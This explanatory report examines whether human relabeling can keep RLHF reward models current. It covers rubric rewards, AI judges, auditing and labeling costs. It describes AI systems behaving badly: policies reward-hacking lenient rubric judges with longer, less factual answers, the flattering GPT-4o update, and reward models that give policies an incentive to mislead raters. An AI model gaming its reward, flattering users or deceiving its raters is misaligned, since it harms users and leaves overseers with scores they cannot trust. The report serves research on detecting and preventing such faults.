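The 37% doesn't include the human labels used to fit the formula, which required one for every pair. RewardBench is also a weak measure of reward model quality. Liu and colleagues compared 31 reward models and found that, on seven newer tests, those that scored above 90 on RewardBench were not consistently better than those that scored about 80.

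### How Skywork stretched its human labels

Liu and colleagues at Skywork used human labels to sort through 40 million public pairs. In each of the first stage's eight rounds, they tested a reward model on pairs that people had verified. For every mistake the model made, the system found up to eight similar unverified pairs and had a group of language models label them, using similar human-verified pairs as examples.

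The second stage used no human annotators. In their place, the team used a separate reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs. The system kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the main reward model. Twenty-six million pairs passed.

Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the final dataset. The real number may be much lower, because at the team's stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, nine months of work would produce only about 80,000 to 120,000. Each human label therefore guided at least 50 automatic ones, and possibly more than 200.

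Curation improved the reward model more when human labels guided it. Without curation, the reward model averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks after eight rounds. Curation by language models and a reward model raised the average to 74.2 without human guidance and to 79.0 with it. Adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the guided version to 83.0, but the unguided one only to 74.5.

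AI help also made the human labels better. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when annotators also had search engines, AI assistants and written guidance for each pair.

Most relevant to relabeling, the language models on their own matched 75% of the objective human-verified labels and 63% of the subjective ones. With human guidance and similar verified examples, they matched 93% and 84%. But when a policy has just developed a new behavior, there are no similar verified examples for its outputs. People would have to label some of those outputs before the AI could extend their judgement to the rest, and this couldn't be tested with Skywork's public pairs.

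### What a rubric saves

With a rubric, an expert can grade answers that the policy hasn't written yet. Suppose a doctor writes three criteria for a question about a child's fever. The answer should give the right dose for the child's weight (5 points), explain when to seek urgent care (3 points), and ask about other medicines (2 points). An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

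$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that gets the dose right and asks about other medicines, but leaves out urgent care, scores 0.7.

The saving depends on how often the developer reuses the rubric. A rubric that takes ten hours to write, at $100 an hour plus a 50% markup, costs $1,500. The table leaves out the small cost of the AI judge.

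| Answers graded with one rubric | Expert time per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 minutes | $37.50 |
| 400 | 1.5 minutes | $3.75 |
| 4,000 | 9 seconds | $0.38 |

Forty answers per prompt is realistic for a training run that goes through its prompts five times and generates eight answers each time. At that number, the rubric saves no time over an expert who spends 15 minutes on each answer, or 10 hours in total. A rubric that takes one hour to write would cut that time to a tenth.

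The gain in speed is more certain. The expert finishes before training starts, so nobody has to wait for labels after that. But a rubric for the fever question can't be used to grade answers to any other question, whereas a reward model applies what it learns from one comparison to many prompts. A developer who trains on 12,500 medical prompts would need 12,500 rubrics, which would cost almost $19 million at ten hours each. Many research projects therefore have AI write the rubrics too.

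### Rubrics go out of date

A criterion stops being useful for training once every answer meets it, because it no longer separates better answers from worse ones. *RARE* (2026) tracked the number of criteria on which all eight answers to a prompt got full credit, and that number kept growing as the policy changed.

The same project tested whether updating the rubric helps. Starting from one version of the policy, it continued training in two separate runs, one with the old rubric and one with a rubric revised using evidence from the latest three training steps. The revised rubric's advantage was 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 points after 20. The gain is small, but both runs saw the same data in the same order, so the rubric must have caused it.

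If every answer actually gives the right dose, the criterion has served its purpose, but the policy may still develop a fault that no criterion covers. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a policy trained to write research reports began answering in Python code, which its fixed rubric did not penalize. The project then compared the policy's current answers with each other and generated new criteria from the differences. One of these criteria penalized irrelevant code, and the policy then produced less of it.

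*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) generates new criteria by comparing the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy, and reports improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that even physician-written rubrics don't adapt as a policy improves. In both DR Tulu and the work by Rezaei and colleagues, a language model writes the new criteria. It can keep pace with training, but the expert whose judgement the rubric was supposed to spread is no longer involved.

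Changing the rubric also makes progress harder to measure. If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 after the rubric changes, the policy may have improved or the new rubric may be easier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, suggests keeping broad criteria such as factuality and safety fixed and updating only the detailed ones. It also cites a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, some true reward exists that the list doesn't predict at all. No list can therefore work for every purpose, though a careful one may still work for the purpose it was written for.

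### How a policy exploits a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how an AI judge's mistakes change during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

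When grading the starting policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. During training, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to mark as met. The table shows the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
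| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the cheap judge, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was false. The judge was right 83% of the time, but training rewarded the policy for finding answers it misjudged. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the cheap judge to about the same extent.

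The results for GPT-OSS-120B are more encouraging, because its errors didn't become more common as the policy changed. But it was judging a much smaller and weaker model, and a developer training the world's most capable model doesn't have a clearly stronger model to use as a judge.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly identical proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. Each kind made up roughly a third of the errors. The cheap judge made about seven times as many errors as the accurate one. Because the judges make similar kinds of mistakes, a second AI judge is less useful as a check on the first.

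Even a perfect judge can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were more complete (up 1.07), but less factually correct (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and much less concise (down 2.91).

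Much of this is because the rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on checking facts or avoiding faults. The policy could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, and the number of false claims rose too. This is the same fault as in the invented 900-word answer, except that the score came from a rubric instead of a reward model.

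AI wrote these rubrics. The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench did better, with 22.5% of the weight on checking facts and avoiding faults. Still, listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. No people compared the answers in this part of the study, so the panel may have undervalued the longer ones.

### Which user reactions Meta kept

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta tried five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart, and a written comment about the response. It trained models to predict these signals and kept two, continuing and the thumbs-up, to choose training examples. The main reward still comes from paid annotators because Meta can control what they judge and how, and because the user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

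Noise alone would not be a big problem with millions of conversations, but Meta also found four systematic biases:

- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one. They wait for the final answer, so the prediction model learned to prefer long answers to questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, when the character is saying thank you and good night. The model can learn that flattery earns approval.
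- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, get a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others. The model can score a response by recognizing the kind of conversation, without assessing its quality.
- A user who was already happy or annoyed tends to stay that way, so the model gives too much weight to the mood of earlier turns.

More data would only teach the model these biases more reliably. User reactions are safer to use when they closely reflect the product's purpose, such as when a programmer accepts an edit from Cursor.

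### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that the new reward and other changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the training data was, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. This early assessment does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

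OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, so its automatic tests missed the problem. Results from its other tests of behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the test and trial results over their impressions and released the update.

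The release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick because OpenAI could restore an old model instead of retraining the new one.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so feedback was plentiful. But the live trial relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, whether users liked the answers, and could not show that they liked them for a bad reason. The few people who noticed the problem had spent time with the model and knew how it was supposed to behave. OpenAI has since said that it will give such hands-on testing more weight, and that problems with a model's behavior can block a release even when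 the metrics are good.

### Auditing the judge

An AI judge is a stand-in for human judgement, like the reward model it replaces or trains. If it shares the policy's blind spots, cheap labels don't solve the problem that relabeling was meant to solve. Using an AI judge therefore shifts the developer's concern from affording enough labels to making sure they are accurate.

A common safeguard is to compare the training judge with a stronger one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a judge from a different model family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as a sign of exploitation. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect this test, because it shifts the gap by the same amount at every step. But no gap appears if both judges share a bias, just as two reward models trained on the same raters' labels can agree on a bad score. If each judge misses a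 fault 10% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If they miss it in the same answers, the second judge doesn't help. The similar errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggest that judges are often closer to the second case.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much probability it gave those answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Because the measure depends on the rubric, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

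Only people can check for a fault that all the AI judges share, but defenders of AI feedback reply that checking takes far fewer labels than training. Measuring a 5% error rate to within one percentage point takes 1,825 random checks, however many verdicts the AI judges give. At 15 minutes each, the checks take 456 hours and cost about $68,000 at expert rates. A hundred experts could finish them in less than five hours each. A relabeling round of 10,000 labels, also with one judgement each, would cost $375,000 at the same rates.

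That calculation assumes that the auditors are always right. In Skywork's data, people working without AI tools matched the verified labels only 81% of the time on objective pairs and 76% on subjective ones. If auditors are wrong a share $h$ of the time, the judge is wrong a share $e$ of the time, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share

$$e + h - 2eh$$

of the pairs. With auditors who are wrong 20% of the time, a judge with a 5% error rate produces 23% disagreement, and one with a 10% error rate produces 26%. The difference between a good judge and one that is twice as bad shrinks from five points to three, in much noisier data. Measuring the judge's error rate to within one point then takes about 19,000 labels, more than a full relabeling round. Audits are cheap only if the auditors are accurate, which for expert work means giving them enough time and good tools.

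An audit also has to be repeated as the policy changes. In the medical run with the cheap judge, the share of false new credit rose by 26 percentage points during training, so a check at the start would have been badly out of date by the end. The audit sample also has to include answers the judge is sure about, because methods like RLTHF hardly check those.

Developers could test their audits in advance by planting a known bias in an AI judge and seeing how many human labels their auditors need before they notice the policy exploiting it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant such a bias, which lets them identify when the exploitation starts. They note that in real training, several biases are usually mixed together and the signs are subtle.

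If an audit finds a fault that people can describe, as with the research reports written in Python, adding one criterion may correct it. Otherwise the judge needs new human labels as examples.

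## The argument that human relabeling cannot keep up, premise by premise

The case against human relabeling can be set out in six steps.

1. Training keeps producing outputs unlike those that people have labeled.
2. The reward model is unreliable on the new outputs until people judge some of them.
3. The number of labels needed grows with the number of outputs.
4. Time, price and the size of the workforce limit how many labels people can supply.
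5. Labels arrive after the policy has moved on.
6. So the reward model falls ever further behind the policy.

The argument also assumes that raters judge the outputs correctly. If they don't, relabeling can fail even when it is fast and cheap.

Writers on RLHF have defended some of these steps and rejected others. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, writes that having people judge every response usually costs too much, so developers train on fixed datasets instead. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a forum post, predicts that the available human labor will not be enough to align AI systems robustly. The post describes the opposite view as the usual one: developers can pay as many people as they need, and a few thousand samples seem to be enough anyway. It gives no figures for either view.

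The most useful survey is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). They call a problem *tractable* if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and *fundamental* if solving it would take something other than RLHF, though they acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp. An outdated reward model is a tractable problem, because developers usually collect fresh labels after a certain amount of training. People's inability to judge difficult work is a fundamental one. If Casper and colleagues are right, the six steps cover only the tractable problem and omit the more serious problem of judging difficult work.

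### New outputs and unreliable scores

The first two steps have good evidence, including the drop in accuracy that Meta measured from one batch of labels to the next. The best objection is that developers can get more out of old labels than the argument allows. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the original comparisons during training, giving more weight to outputs that the policy has become more likely to write. If an answer is now five times as likely as when raters judged it, it counts about five times as much. This improved results on summaries and chatbot answers without new human labeling.

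Reweighting of this kind can't help with an answer that nobody judged. If the labeled data contains no 900-word answers, there are none to give more weight to. Once a policy has moved as far from its starting point as Anthropic's did, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons probably contains few or no outputs like the current ones.

Engineers can also update a scoring model much more often than raters deliver labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a policy to write critiques and uses a second model to score them. It updates the scoring model at every training iteration, because that model would otherwise go out of date as the policy's writing changed.

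A harder problem for relabeling is that raters see only the kinds of answers the policy still writes. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives low scores to clarifying questions. The policy stops asking them, so the next batch of comparisons contains none, and raters can't show that they prefer them. Casper and colleagues warn that such errors can build up and become hard to correct once the policy no longer produces varied answers. Collecting ten times as many labels on the policy's own outputs wouldn't fix this, but mixing in answers from older versions or other models would. Meta partly does this by pairing responses from different model variants.

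There is also a theoretical reason to expect labels on current outputs to help. Sun cites two results about a policy that imitates an expert over $T$ steps and makes mistakes at a rate $\epsilon$ in situations like those it trained on. If it trained only on situations the expert got into, the bound on its total mistakes grows with $T^2\epsilon$, because each mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and more mistakes. If the expert also labels the situations the policy gets into, the bound grows with $T\epsilon$. Over 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, leaving out a constant factor. The expert in these proofs gives the correct step each time, which is far more informative than a comparison, so the numbers themselves don't apply to RLHF.

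### Do more outputs require more labels?

*RLHF Deciphered* states the third step in its strongest form. It defines *output coverage* as the share of all possible outputs for the dataset's prompts that people have labeled. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such as Meta's LLaMA, can write $32{,}000^{250}$ answers of 250 tokens, or about $10^{1126}$. Coverage is therefore practically zero however much a developer spends on labeling. Many reward functions fit the labeled outputs perfectly, and almost all of them are wrong on the unlabeled ones.

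Reward models predict raters' choices reasonably well before training starts, when coverage is also practically zero, so low coverage alone doesn't show that labeling can't keep up. With low coverage, a reward model has to generalize, but it doesn't necessarily need twice as many labels when the policy writes twice as many answers. Estimating a 5% fault rate to within one percentage point takes 1,825 random labels whether the policy writes a million answers or a billion.

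However, the third step is true for dangerous faults. Suppose a developer will accept at most ten dangerous answers a day. With a million answers a day, the fault rate has to stay below 1 in 100,000. To be 95% sure of that, raters would have to check 300,000 random answers without finding a dangerous one. With 400 million answers a day, they would have to check 120 million. Both are 30% of the day's answers, so the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of answers. Random relabeling can keep average quality up, but it can't show that a heavily used model almost never gives a dangerous answer. For that, developers need to search for faults, limit what the model can do, or both.

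Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how few expert judgements training needs. They studied tasks where an expert could judge any one output, but the policy writes far too many for experts to judge them all. One policy, the small open model Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and another, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Larger Claude models stood in for the experts, writing a detailed assessment of each output and then scoring it.

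Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. It raised the stories' scores by 39 points out of 100 and the plans' scores by 18. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the most that training could achieve. They then had a weaker model do the scoring, and regularly retrained that model on the expert's judgements of the policy's latest outputs. For the plans, this achieved the full gain with a tenth as many expert judgements. For the stories, it achieved the full gain with a third as many, and about 80% of the gain with a twentieth as many.

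The written assessments made a big difference. When the scoring model learned only from the expert's scores, the policy overoptimized within 200 training steps of every update. But explaining judgements is slow. Amazon's raters took about six times as long per item when they explained their choices aloud. If written assessments slowed the work as much, a tenth as many judgements would take 60% of the hours, and a third as many would take twice the hours.

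The number of judgements grew as training went on. In the lightest version for stories, the expert assessed 3,000 outputs at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 steps. Ye and Benton fixed that schedule in advance, so we can't tell from it whether later stretches of training needed as many judgements as earlier ones.

### Behind, or ever further behind?

Late labels don't by themselves imply that the reward model falls further and further behind. Suppose changes in the policy make $n$ new labels necessary each week, and raters supply $q$. If $n$ is larger than $q$, the backlog after $t$ weeks is

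$$(n - q)\,t$$

If training needs 30,000 labels a week and labelers supply 25,600, the backlog grows by 4,400 a week and reaches a full week's work in about six weeks. If training needs only 20,000, the backlog doesn't grow, even if every label takes three weeks to arrive. The reward model is then always three weeks out of date, which may be harmful, but the delay doesn't increase over time.

The developer also has some control over $n$, because a policy that changes more slowly needs fewer new labels per week. Casper and colleagues treat the amount of training between batches of labels as a setting to tune. Too little training wastes information in the existing labels, while too much lets the policy reach outputs that the reward model can't score reliably.

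One objection is that developers can't afford to repeat the training, however fast the labels arrive. Slides from the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), a talk about models that keep learning after release, say that post-training with reinforcement learning is so large and expensive that it "cannot be done repeatedly". That is too strong, since Meta released a new version of its character model about once a month and Cursor could update Composer every five hours. It may still be true of the longest training runs at the leading laboratories, but in that case computing limits the cycle, not human labeling.

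### Holding the policy until labels arrive

A developer can also stop training and wait. Labels are late only if the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

Ye and Benton did this in one set of experiments. Every 50 training steps, they had the expert judge about 100 new outputs. If the average score had clearly fallen, they stopped training, collected new assessments and updated the scoring model before training again. They checked this often because they found overoptimization hard to reverse, as Wolf and colleagues had in their repeated rounds. With human experts at 15 minutes per output and $100 an hour, each check would take 25 hours and cost $2,500, and 25 experts could finish it in an hour. A run of 700 steps would need 14 checks, costing $35,000, much less than a full round of expert labels would cost.

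Pausing takes time, which matters if a competitor doesn't pause. Four rounds of relabeling with a one-week turnaround add four weeks to a release. But waiting is in the developer's own interest up to a point, because a competitor that skips the relabeling and keeps training against the same reward model doesn't get a better model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a policy that went twice as far as the point of peak quality kept only 61% of its peak gain.

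A developer that waits for labels can lose ground to competitors in two other situations. The first is when customers can't see the flaw. The users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update seemed to like it, so a company that had held it back for expert labels might have lost some of them to a less careful rival. The second is when a competitor has a training signal that doesn't depend on people, such as tests that check whether code works. The competitor can then improve its model every day while the first developer waits for raters, which pushes the first developer more toward replacing its raters than toward overoptimizing. There seem to be no public figures on what a week's delay costs a leading laboratory, so we can only guess how strong the competitive pressure is.

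The developer could train the same policy on automatically checked tasks while waiting for labels. This keeps the computers in use, but it changes the policy, so the labels may again apply to an outdated version when they arrive.

Pausing training also doesn't stop people from using a model that has already been released. If that model writes a million answers a day, 1% of them have a certain fault, and the correction takes three weeks, users will get 210,000 faulty answers. That is tolerable if the fault is a paragraph of unnecessary background. If the fault is that an agent deletes a customer's files, even a one-day turnaround is too slow, and the developer has to withdraw the model or restrict what it can do. Continual correction works when a few faulty outputs can't do serious damage before the labels arrive.

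### When raters can't judge the outputs

Fresh labels can correct a reward model only if they are right often enough. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people checked a model's summaries and missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also cite 2022 research in which people missed security flaws introduced by AI coding assistants.

The more recent evidence is less direct. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, developers comparing programs judged security less accurately than correctness, and Skywork's annotators got about a fifth of the objective pairs wrong without AI tools. Neither study had people judge work that clearly exceeded their skill, and the output of current models is much harder to check than that of 2022 models.

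An example from Casper and colleagues shows how missed details can reverse a comparison. Type A answers are always worth 1 to the rater. Type B answers are worth 10, but raters recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise consider them worthless. Raters therefore choose A in 60% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score A higher. If most raters miss a dangerous error in a well-written answer, the reward model learns to score that answer higher too, and more comparisons would only reinforce the mistake. This gives the policy an incentive to mislead raters, a problem that Casper and colleagues also class as fundamental.

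The usual reply is to give raters help. In Anthropic's 2022 paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than they did alone, and also better than the assistant alone. Skywork's annotators also produced more useful labels with search engines and AI help. *Quick thoughts* objects that this reasoning can be circular, since it treats the new system as safe because the assistant was safe, and nobody has shown that the assistant was. An assistant that shares the policy's blind spots would also leave the rater's most important mistakes uncorrected.

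The post therefore proposes that developers build only AI systems whose behavior people feel able to judge without help. This would keep human labels meaningful, but developers would give up much of what they hope to sell. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, takes a middle position. It argues that the tasks aren't too hard yet, so developers can simply pay people to judge them, but that this will eventually stop working.

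### What runs out first

The limits on human supply matter more for some tasks than for others. The table shows what it would take to collect 25,600 comparisons every week, the size of one round in the periodic method that Asghari and colleagues tested. One person judges each pair, and everyone works 30 productive hours a week. The two-hour figure for agent work is an assumption, because the closest measured time is 68 minutes and many agents now do longer jobs. The costs include only pay.

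| | Short chat replies | Expert answers | Agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Hourly pay | $15 | $100 | $100 |
| Hours per week | 427 | 6,400 | 51,200 |
| People | 14 | 213 | about 1,700 |
| Pay per week | $6,400 | $640,000 | $5.1 million |
| Pay per year | $333,000 | $33 million | $266 million |
| What runs out first | Time | People | Money, if experts can judge the work |

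For chat replies, the first limit is the time needed to prepare the outputs, check the labels and retrain. Money and the number of raters are not serious limits. A hundred raters could finish the week's comparisons in less than five hours each.

Expert answers would cost about 3% of a $1 billion annual budget for human data. It would be harder to find 213 experts who can spend 30 hours a week on them, or nearly 1,200 if they work as few hours as Mercor's contractors seem to. A vendor may not have that many in a narrow specialty.

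Pay alone for labeling agent work would take up more than a quarter of the same $1 billion. If three people judged each pair, the vendor added 50% and the developer kept 80% of the pairs, the cost would be about $1.5 billion a year. Money is therefore the first limit if the experts can tell which agent did better. Otherwise, their competence is the limit at any budget. A tenfold reduction in labels, like the one Asghari and colleagues measured with simulated raters, would cut weekly pay to about $512,000 and the workforce to about 170, but it wouldn't help raters who can't see the faults.

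All these figures are for one policy. The CoLLAS keynote describes a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which keeps learning about the company's business. If each of the 500 models changed in its own way and needed its own weekly round of expert comparisons, the work would require about 107,000 experts and cost $16.6 billion a year in pay. The models would presumably share many faults, so one set of labels could correct some of those faults in every model. But correcting faults that came from a company's own data would require people who know that company, and a vendor can't recruit them from the general workforce.
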